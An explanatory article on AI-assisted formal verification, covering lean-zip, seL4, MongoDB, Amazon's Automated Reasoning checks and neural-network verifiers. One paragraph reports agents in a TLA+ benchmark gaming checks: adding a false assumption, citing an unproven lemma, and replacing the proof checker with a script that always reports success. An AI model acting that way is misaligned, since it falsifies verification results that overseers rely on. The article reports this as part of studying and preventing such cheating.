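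The program goes through the list and remembers the largest number so far. A verifier can't try every list, so it relies on loop invariants, statements that are true before the loop starts and remain true after each pass. The important one is the last, that m is at least as large as each of the first i numbers. At the start, i is 1 and m is the first number, so this holds. If the next number is larger than m, it becomes the new m, which is then larger than all the earlier numbers. If it isn't, m can stay as it is. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the list, so the invariant covers the whole list and gives the second postcondition.

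Dafny sends each of these steps to an SMT solver. For the middle step, the solver looks for a case in which the invariant holds before a pass and fails after it, and finds none. These checks are automatic, but a person or a model has to supply the invariants. Without the last invariant, the program would still find the maximum, but Dafny would reject it because it could no longer prove the postcondition.

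The specification needs both postconditions. Without the second, a verifier would accept a program that always returns the first number in the list. Without the first, it would accept a program for 64-bit numbers that always returns 2⁶³ − 1.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, inspected a sample of programs that models had written and proved correct. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from other languages.

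An easier specification to write is a slow program that is obviously correct, as de Moura (2026) suggests in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* To find the maximum of a list, that program could sort the list and take the last number. The proof must then show that the fast program always gives the same answer.

### The theorem about lean-zip

The C library zlib compresses data in many programs. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organization that develops Lean, had Claude convert it to Lean. Claude wrote a readable version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. De Moura reports that Claude needed minimal guidance and had no special training for theorem proving. Work had also begun on a faster version and a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one.

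With shortened names, the main theorem about the result, lean-zip, is:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 2^30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Compressing any data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (one gibibyte) at any compression level and then decompressing it returns the original. The size limit comes from Claude's proof, not from the compression format. The proof used "fuel", a fixed budget of steps, and the limit guarantees that the budget is large enough. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed the limit.

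The theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that return their input unchanged, so compatibility with the zlib format needs other evidence, such as zlib's tests. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it doesn't apply to a file that an attacker constructs without a compressor.

### Two bugs outside the proofs

In April, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Lean kernel bug behind the Collatz "disproof", published a test of lean-zip in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me). Gopinathan removed all the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. The agent then attacked the program overnight, mainly by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. It found two bugs in more than 105 million runs.

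One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use this to make a program unavailable to its users, which is called a denial of service. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first. Nobody had proved any theorem about this part of lean-zip.

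The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and may write far more, overwriting other data in memory. A ZIP header with a particular false size triggered this bug too. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and Lean's developers soon had a fix.

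The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own compiled code and nothing that contradicted the theorems.

### Whether lean-zip was "verified"

Commenters on Hacker News argued about the title of Gopinathan's post. Some found it misleading because the compression theorem proved in Lean was still true. Fixing the runtime and the archive code removes both bugs without changing the proof. One commenter compared the title to blaming a test suite for a bug in a file it never tested.

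Gopinathan and others replied that the whole running program is a fair target, because users who lose money to a memory error won't care whether it was in the application or the runtime, especially if they had heard the software was verified. One commenter added that even a "Hello, world" program needs a surprisingly long specification if you don't trust its author. The program should print the greeting, but it also shouldn't read your passwords or send them anywhere.

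Both sides agree on the facts and mostly dispute the word "verified". The critics of the title are right that the proof held up. The verified code also withstood millions of hostile inputs, which is good evidence that the method works where it is applied. But the archive code, which had no proof, probably needed one most because it reads untrusted files. A description such as "verified compression and decompression, unverified archive handling" would have prevented most of the argument.

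The runtime is a more general problem, because people who rely on a theorem have to trust only the prover's kernel, while people who run a program also have to trust the compiler and runtime. The verified checker con-leche has the same weakness. Some projects avoid part of this problem. Slides from Lean describe SampCert, a verified program that adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy. Amazon uses it in production, but the deployed code comes from a custom translator instead of Lean's compiler, so users have to trust the translator. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, went further and extended their proofs to the compiled program.

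### Finding proofs for an operating-system kernel

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C. Proving it correct in Isabelle took roughly 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, presented at the systems conference OSDI in 2026, tests how much of that work a model can do when people have already written the statements to be proved.

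Many of the theorems are Hoare triples. One is about an operation that swaps two capabilities, which are records of what a process may access. If the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist) before the swap, it contains none afterwards. The human proof has three steps, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to prove the theorem, partly because they cited lemmas that don't exist.

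The OSDI system uses a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on 181,887 steps from existing seL4 proofs. The system searches for a proof as follows:

1. The model suggests 128 possible next steps for a promising state.
2. Isabelle tries each step. If a step fails, the system tries replacing the tactic, or replacing a nonexistent fact with the real one whose name is most similar.
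3. Other Isabelle tools look for counterexamples and duplicates among the new states, and the system discards those.
4. The system ranks the remaining states by the average log-probability that the model gave to the steps leading there, and continues from the best.

If this fails, Sledgehammer makes a final attempt to prove the 16 best states. The third step can save a lot of time. In the search for a proof of a theorem about overflow in machine arithmetic, the model suggested 8,445 proof steps. About 44% led to duplicate states, and slightly more than half of the others led to states that had counterexamples and were therefore unprovable.

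The system proved 77.6% of about 2,800 theorems that were not in its training data, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. It proved 69.8% of the theorems from parts of seL4 that were entirely absent from training. However, it mostly proved the easy ones. The theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test, and it proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines.

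The comparison also leaves out agents built on the strongest models. These agents can run Isabelle and revise their proofs for hours. In a test on 200 theorems, replacing the small trained model with the general-purpose model DeepSeek v3.2 lowered the success rate from 70% to 52%, even with Sledgehammer and a search for similar proofs. That result may not hold for newer models.

### At most one primary in MongoDB

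Databases such as MongoDB keep copies of their data on several servers. One server, the primary, accepts changes and passes them on to the others. If it fails, the others elect a new primary, and each election starts a new numbered term. Two primaries in the same term could accept conflicting changes, so the protocol must ensure that each term has at most one.

Proving this requires an inductive invariant, which works like a loop invariant except that each pass of the loop is a step by any of the servers. The property "at most one primary per term" is not enough. Suppose server A is the primary in term 5 and server B already has enough votes to become primary in the same term. The property still holds, but it fails if B becomes primary in the next step.

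This situation can't arise, but the proof has to show why. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang et al., 2026) explains an invariant that a model found for etcd, a different system that uses a similar protocol. Every leader has votes from a majority, and no server votes for two candidates in the same term. Any two majorities share at least one server, and that server voted for only one candidate in the term, so a term can have only one leader.

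MongoDB's protocol is harder because servers can join or leave, which changes what counts as a majority. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, found an invariant by giving the model one small problem at a time. An older algorithm, IC3, looks for a state from which the next step would break the property. The model proposes a condition that rules out that state, and other programs reject the condition if they find that it also rules out a state the protocol can reach. The process repeats until no such states are left for IC3 to find.

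Asking a model for the whole invariant at once works less well. On a simpler protocol for committing transactions, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 44 attempts, because each proposal included some condition that was too strong and the error message didn't show which one. With IC3, Claude succeeded in two requests and 171 seconds. Across 29 protocols, Claude alone solved 23, the weaker Gemini 3 Flash with IC3 solved 27, and Claude with IC3 solved all 29.

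MongoDB's protocol took 75 minutes, the longest of the 29. The result had fifteen extra conditions, seven of which turned out to be enough. The programs had tested the conditions only for small numbers of servers. A coding agent then used TLAPS, the proof system for the specification language TLA+, to write a proof for any number of servers.

Nanjing University's *Recent Research Progress* (2026) describes this proof as 6,308 lines long and calls the process fully automated. Cao and colleagues, writing a few weeks earlier, describe a proof of more than 3,000 lines, none written by a person, produced with minimal human intervention. The two accounts may describe successive versions.

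The theorem is about a TLA+ model of the protocol, and MongoDB's code could differ from that model. The theorem also covers only the number of primaries, so it doesn't guarantee, for example, that the servers will ever elect one.

### Success rates in Dafny, Verus and Lean

In 2025 Bursuc and colleagues tested nine language models on "vericoding", their term for writing a program from a specification and proving that the program meets it. The test included thousands of specifications. The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the error messages after every failure. One of the three languages in the test was Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust.

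| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The languages differ partly in how much of the proof the SMT solver handles. In Dafny, the model mainly has to find the right invariants and hints, whereas a Lean proof of the same program usually has to spell out the induction, with tactics for the individual steps.

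Verus also uses an SMT solver, but its proofs must account for the limited size of machine integers. When a Dafny program adds two integers, the sum is always exact because Dafny's integers can be as large as necessary. A Verus program may use 64-bit integers, and the proof must then also show that the sum fits into 64 bits. Bursuc and colleagues add that Verus is newer and that models have fewer examples of it to learn from.

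The low score for Lean also reflects the test's setup. A person writing Lean sees the remaining goals after every step, but the models received them only five times per task. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models' Lean training was mostly on mathematics. De Moura argues that Lean's detailed feedback is an advantage for AI in the long run, because an SMT solver often reports only success or failure.

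These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and months later Claude wrote and verified a whole compression library in Lean. Models had already improved quickly on an easier test, DafnyBench, in which they restore missing hints, such as invariants, to a finished Dafny program. The best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cautions that DafnyBench doesn't test whether a model can repair a specification or work within a large existing project.

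A November 2026 benchmark uses much harder problems, written in TLA+. Cheng and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on 70 properties of real systems and protocols, after setting aside those that agents could prove easily. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 (44.3%) with three attempts at each. Most failures were incomplete proofs, in which the agent either didn't find a strong enough invariant or didn't connect its lemmas to the goal.

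A good invariant can matter more than the amount of proof a model writes. For ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines of intermediate proofs about messages and synchronization but failed to prove two properties of the system's leaders. GPT-6 Astra proved both properties by treating recorded votes and acknowledgements still in transit as claims of support for a leader, so that one argument covered most of the protocol's steps.

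Some agents cheated. In one run, an agent added a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. In another, an agent cited a lemma without proving it. In a third, an agent replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. None of these tricks used a bug in the prover, which is consistent with Breitner's experience that agents don't attack Lean's kernel unless asked to. Cheng and colleagues stopped all three by making the specifications read-only, tracking which lemmas each proof depends on, and running the final check in a fresh environment that the agents couldn't change.

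### What people still do

As models write more of the proofs, more of the remaining work is in specifications, management and review. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that compiled programs behave like their source code. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that one expert, directing several agents at once, moved CompCert from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The expert intervened 1,071 times. Almost 89% of the interventions were about workflow and coordination, and only three gave technical direction. However, the project had an unusual advantage because CompCert already had a specification and a complete proof to follow.

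Agents also wrote the proofs in a project on liblzma, a widely used C decompression library. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes how people controlled the specifications and approved any changes. The project produced 22 theorems about parts of the library, including some on memory safety. It also exposed undefined behavior in a case involving empty input.

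Maintenance may become easier too. A small change to a program can break many of its proofs, so the seL4 developers had to organize theirs carefully to limit the damage. ImperialViolet's *zstd lean* (2026), about a decompressor written in Lean, suggests that broken proofs matter less if a model can write new ones. Any proof that the checker accepts will usually do.

Replacing a specification, however, changes what the proof means, so people still have to review specifications, although models can help. Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in specifications while preparing their benchmark. One was in MongoDB's specification for transactions. A transaction is supposed to read the database as it was at a single moment, but the specification allowed it to go through two routers that read the data as of different times. An agent found this problem, which earlier automatic checks had missed because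 they used only one router.

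## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks on chatbot answers

Companies often already have a specification for their chatbot's answers, such as a staff handbook or refund policy, but a prover can't directly use a document written in ordinary language. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that translates such a document into logic and checks the chatbot's answers against the result. The service is part of Amazon Bedrock, the platform through which AWS customers run AI models. AWS released a preview in December 2024 and the full version in August 2025.

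### From a handbook to a verdict

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, described the design, and An, Bayless and colleagues later revised the paper. A language model goes through the document passage by passage and extracts variables and rules. Suppose a handbook says that full-time staff with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave, that nobody is eligible in the first 12 months, and that contractors are not eligible. The rules might be:

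```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligible)
(=> (<= tenureMonths 12) (not eligible))
(=> isContractor (not eligible))
```

The operator comes first in this notation, and `=>` means "implies". Each variable also has a description in plain English.

People can then review the rules, an optional step that can take a lot of work. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. For reviewers who don't know logic, the service rewrites each rule in English using fixed templates rather than a language model, which might introduce new mistakes. It also warns about contradictory rules and generates test cases.

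When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into facts and a claim. If an employee writes "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot answers "Yes", the facts are `isFullTime` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the claim is `eligible`. An SMT solver checks whether the rules, the facts and the claim can all hold together, and then whether they can if the claim is negated. Here are the results for four employees who all get the answer "Yes":

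| Facts | With "eligible" | With "not eligible" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| full-time, 18 months | possible | impossible | Valid |
| full-time, 3 months | impossible | possible | Invalid |
| 24 months | possible | possible | Satisfiable |
| full-time contractor, 18 months | impossible | impossible | Impossible |

The first employee can't be ineligible without breaking a rule, so the answer follows from the handbook. The second answer contradicts the handbook. The third employee didn't mention working full-time, so the rules don't determine the answer. The service then returns two scenarios, one where the claim is true and one where it is false, and the difference between them shows what information is missing.

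The last row shows a mistake in the rules. The handbook's third sentence is an exception to the first, but the model translated them separately, so a full-time contractor is both eligible and ineligible. Anything follows from a contradiction, so without the verdict "Impossible" the service could approve any answer to this contractor. An and colleagues found the same problem in Ryanair's refund policy, where one rule denied refunds to everyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and another granted refunds to passengers denied boarding.

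Adding `(not isContractor)` to the first rule's conditions fixes the handbook example, but it also changes the first row's verdict to Satisfiable, because that employee never said they weren't a contractor. The chatbot can restore the Valid verdict by answering "Yes, provided you are not a contractor". An and colleagues had a language model revise answers in this way, using the service's feedback on policies from real businesses. After three rounds, the share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46%.

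### How an SMT solver reaches its answer

An SMT solver combines a search over true and false values with separate procedures for arithmetic and other kinds of data. For the first row of the table, it checks whether the employee could be ineligible.

The search first treats `tenureMonths = 18` and `tenureMonths > 12` as two unrelated statements, each either true or false. The facts make `isFullTime` and `tenureMonths = 18` true, and the negated claim makes `eligible` false. By the first rule, `tenureMonths > 12` must be false, since otherwise the employee would be eligible. These true and false values satisfy all the rules.

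The arithmetic procedure then finds that a number equal to 18 must be greater than 12. The solver adds this as a new constraint and searches again. Now `tenureMonths > 12` has to be true, which breaks the first rule. No other combination is left to try, so the constraints are unsatisfiable and the chatbot's answer is Valid.

When the facts leave a value open, the solver tries one and backtracks if it leads to a conflict. For the employee with 24 months, it can set `isFullTime` to false, which allows `eligible` to be false too. That combination is one of the two scenarios the service returns.

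Company rules suit this method because they rarely need more than comparisons, simple sums and lists of options. Exponents and irrational numbers are harder, and the service may return "Too complex" for them.

### Where the guarantee ends

The solver's result is exact for the formulas it receives, but a language model writes those formulas and can get them wrong. If an employee writes "I'm full-time and started 13 days ago" and the model records this as `tenureMonths = 13`, the solver correctly proves that someone with 13 months of service is eligible, and the service approves a wrong answer.

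AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the variable descriptions the most important factor in getting translations right. If the description of `tenureMonths` is only "How long the employee has worked", a model may not convert "2 years" into 24 months. A better description gives the unit and explains the conversion.

Some information has no matching variable in the policy. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might pass as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The service will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but it never blocks an answer itself, so the customer's software has to check that list.

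The document can also be unclear. Ryanair's policy offers a refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but An and colleagues couldn't tell whether this includes passengers who flew anyway, which only the airline can settle. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026), Cook, who founded Amazon's work in this area, names translation and disagreement over what rules mean among the biggest challenges.

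### Translating three times

Three research systems from 2023, Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC, already used a language model to translate problems for a solver. They translated the background rules and the question together each time, so nobody could review the rules in advance. Logic-LM could use several kinds of solver and revised its translations after errors. SatLM used an SMT solver. LINC used a prover for first-order logic, translated each problem several times and took a majority vote on the verdicts.

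A vote on verdicts can miss a bad translation. If one model writes `tenureMonths = 18` and another writes `tenureMonths = 81`, both lead to Valid. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, collected 950 translations by language models and compared each with a reference version. Of these, 260 had a different meaning from the reference but gave the same verdict. (The collection left out translations that failed to run, so this is not an overall error rate.)

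Amazon's service has three language models translate the exchange, and the solver tests whether their translations are logically equivalent. It treats `tenureMonths = 24` and `tenureMonths = 2 × 12` as equivalent, even though the text differs. If the third model writes `tenureMonths = 2`, the service by default returns "Translation ambiguous", along with two competing readings and a case in which they differ.

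Agreement among the three models is good evidence that a translation is correct, but not proof, because all three can misread a sentence in the same way. It also can't reveal a wrong rule, since all the translations use the same set of rules. Singh and colleagues trained a model to judge a translation directly from the original problem. Its judgement is still statistical, but it ranked a correct translation above a wrong one about 96% of the time, compared with 86% for a vote among five samples.

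### What "up to 99%" measures

An and colleagues tested the service on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents with human-checked answers. They made some answers wrong by removing conditions, negating claims or merging contradictory conditions. The resulting set had 377 valid question-answer pairs and 186 others, and they ran each pair three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody had reviewed the service's rules. They also ran other methods on the same pairs, including language models acting as judges.

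| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Three language models as judges, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 92.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 92.7% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 86.4% |
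| LINC | 75 | 1 | 98.7% |

Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. With this requirement, the service approved only 15% of the correct answers. The service takes an average of 5 to 15 seconds per exchange.

The paper's headline figure is "soundness", which An and colleagues define as 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. With three translations, this is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. A service that never approved anything would score 100%, so they also report the share of correct answers approved.

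AWS's marketing is less precise. *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) doesn't define the 99% figure in its title. Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 2*, say that over 99% of the answers flagged as Valid on ConditionalQA really were valid. But that share is 94.4% in An and colleagues' table, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. Buliani and colleagues may have been referring to different test results or may have confused the two measures.

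The share of approvals that are right also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. A third of the answers in the test were wrong, which is a lot for a chatbot in use. If only 5% were wrong and the service's error rates stayed the same, about 99.4% of its approvals would be right. A customer would need to know the chatbot's own error rate before relying on the advertised figure.

Reviewing the rules helps. An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the Ryanair rules, then compared the original and corrected versions on 62 test cases. With the corrected rules, the checks approved 45.5% of correct answers, up from 25%, and no wrong answers, down from two. This is encouraging, but only 18 of the cases had wrong answers, and the team had used some of the tests while correcting the rules. Even with 18 independent cases, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about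 15%.

### Whether newer models still need the solver

On ConditionalQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved more than three times as many correct answers as Amazon's service, and its approvals were almost as reliable (92.7% versus 94.4%). That difference is small, especially since each question appears three times. For a company that can tolerate some wrong approvals, the language model alone looks like the better choice.

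The solver has a clearer advantage when rules interact. An and colleagues give the example of a senior who wants to visit a park in the low season with $35.40. The ticket costs $35.75 with the full senior discount, so a chatbot answers that the money is not enough. But the park also sells credits worth $1 each for 60 cents. Using credits reduces the discount, but buying 15 of them for $9 still brings the total down to about $35.34. The solver found this cheaper combination. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both approved the chatbot's answer, and Opus dismissed the credits without calculating their effect.

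The checkers also differed when a language model could revise a rejected answer up to ten times. Such retries make a lenient checker a particularly poor safeguard, because the model has more chances to get a bad answer approved. The documents did not contain the answers to 14 of the questions. Amazon's service eventually approved an answer to one of these, a panel of three language models approved answers to nine, and a single Claude Sonnet 3.7 approved answers to all 14.

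These models are now old. Newer ones would probably be better judges and better translators, so the results could shift in either direction. Until someone repeats the comparison with current models, the evidence for adding a solver is strongest where wrong approvals have serious consequences or where a company needs to show which rules support an answer.

### A small outside test

The consultancy tecRacer tested the service with a fictional company that insures people against vampires and zombies. Its article *The cure?* (2025) reports that the service approved the answer that basic insurance doesn't cover 51 zombies, since the limit is 50. In a second run, the service returned "Translation ambiguous" for the same answer. tecRacer describes the data as identical, although the printed questions differ by one word ("hold" and "held"). The solver can't have caused the change in either case,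 because "Translation ambiguous" means that the translations differed.

Another result suggests a gap in the rules. The company covers at most four vampires and doesn't allow vampires and zombies in the same coverage area. The chatbot said that a customer with five vampires and ten zombies together was covered, which seems plainly wrong, but the service returned Satisfiable, possibly because the rule it had extracted was about whether the creatures may live together, not whether the insurance covers them. The test had only a handful of questions, so it can't confirm or refute Amazon's error rates.

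### Reported uses and costs

Most published customer accounts come from AWS and its partners. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, a repost of an AWS article, describes an Amazon team that installs charging points for electric vehicles. Reviewing a proposal used to take an expert about eight hours. Now a language model extracts the technical values, the service checks them against the regulations, and the review takes minutes. Experts still make the decision. An education company uses ten rules on data protection and student safety to check its chatbot's answers before students see them.

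The article also reports that the carmaker Lucid cut the time for its financial forecasting from weeks to less than a minute. Most of that speedup must come from the forecasting software, because the service only checks the software's results. None of these accounts gives the number of wrong answers the service caught or missed.

Buliani and colleagues estimate that checking 100,000 short answers a month with the service costs $13.60, compared with $80,000 for people to read them all. The total cost could be higher because people may still have to deal with the answers the service doesn't approve, which included 85% of the correct answers in the ConditionalQA test.

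## Proofs about neural networks themselves, from ACAS Xu to small transformers

Amazon's service checks a chatbot's answers one at a time. A prover can also analyze the network itself and prove a claim about its outputs for every input in a given range. So far this works for fairly small networks and for claims expressible as inequalities.

### A two-gigabyte table in 45 networks

ACAS Xu is an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes measurements of an intruding aircraft and recommends one of five actions: carry on ("clear of conflict"), or make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. According to Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) in *Reluplex*, the developers first stored the recommendations in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then compressed the table into 45 neural networks that together need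 less than three megabytes.

The system uses one network for each combination of the previous recommendation and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each action, and the system recommends the action with the lowest score.

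For an earlier certification, testers had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. However many they run, there are always untested inputs in between. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties as claims about regions of inputs. One of them concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
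- Its heading is almost opposite, at least 3.10 radians from the aircraft's own.
- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

The claim is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score within these limits. This is a modest requirement, because at those speeds the aircraft cover the distance between them in less than a second, and a network could satisfy the property and still recommend a turn far too late.

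### Bounding and splitting

Each unit in such a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up, and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A unit is active if its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. If the set of active units were known, the network would reduce to a linear formula, which is easy for a verifier to analyse.

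Interval bounds, the simplest method, give a range for each unit separately. In the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, both terms lie between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 2. This bound is true but loose, because the two terms can't both be 1. Splitting on the sign of x gives a tighter bound. If x ≥ 0, the second term is 0 and y = x. If x ≤ 0, the first term is 0 and y = −x. In both cases y ≤ 1.

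Splitting on every unit is impractical for larger networks. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Verifiers therefore try to tighten the bounds before they split, for example by bounding each unit with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves y ≤ 1 without splitting. Bound propagation carries such lines through the network layer by layer.

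Lines alone can't always prove the tightest bound. The largest value of y = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − ½) on the same range is ½, at x = ½. At that point the line above the first term is at ¾ and the second term is 0, so lines alone can't prove anything better than y ≤ ¾. If the range is split at x = 0, lines on each part prove y ≤ ½. Branch and bound is the method of bounding a region, splitting it where the bound is too loose, and bounding the parts again.

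### What Reluplex proved in 2017

General SMT solvers, like the one behind Amazon's service, did badly on the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues gave Z3 eight simple problems with four hours for each, and it solved none. Their own solver, Reluplex, has built-in support for ReLU. It lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and repairs this later. Only after five repairs to the same unit does it split the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. Splitting on about 10% of the units often determined the state of all the others.

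The claim about the approaching intruder held for all 42 networks it covered, and the proofs took just under eight hours in total. Another claim took 50 hours to check for a single network. Reluplex ran out of time on some questions, including whether one of the networks ever recommends a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

Some claims turned out to be false. One counterexample confirmed a disagreement between a network and the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. In another case, 35 of 36 networks broke the rule that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers considered this acceptable because the networks are meant to favour the previous recommendation.

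Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, the property that small changes to an input leave the recommendation unchanged. For one input, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the recommendation and proved that no change of at most 0.025 could. Most later work on verification has been about local robustness, usually for images.

### The 2026 competition

The strongest verifier today, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. For a unit that may be active or inactive, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU. The program adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible, and it uses the constraints from each split when it computes the bounds.

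*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual competition, which α,β-CROWN won. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 claims (94%), either by proving them or by finding a counterexample. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu claims within the limit of 116 seconds per claim, including the one about strong turns that Reluplex had failed to settle.

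The field has also grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 claims and was written by Claude over two months for two researchers at Stony Brook University.

These are α,β-CROWN's results for six groups of networks:

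| Networks | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
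| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of the claims about it let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers are almost two thousand times smaller, but α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 of the 200 claims about them. Transformers, which are also the basis of language models, multiply computed values together and use exponentials, both of which are harder to bound than ReLU. The vision transformer benchmark also leaves out the easy claims. Its networks were simplified models with two or three layers, and they classified only about 60% of images correctly.

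Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One network in the competition had been trained so that changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value would not alter its answer. It classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0%. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

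### Rounding errors and contradictory verdicts

Most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the usual 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1. A verifier that calculated a bound this way could "prove" that an output is below ½ when it is really 1. Reluplex measured its accumulated error and corrected it from time to time, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Exact fractions would avoid the problem but are usually at least ten times slower.

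Many verification methods assume the network uses exact arithmetic, but the onboard computer rounds its calculations. The network's output can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, for example, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0.

This causes trouble for the competition's referees. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the claim's limits, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample to the same claim could both count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output misses them by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points, but the referees don't penalize a tool that reported a proof.

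Tools still contradict each other under the new rule. Of 50 claims about an adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported proofs of 34, while Vibecheck and a third tool, PyRAT, each reported counterexamples to 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one claim was reported as both proved and refuted, yet no tool was penalized. Presumably the counterexample fell within the tolerance.

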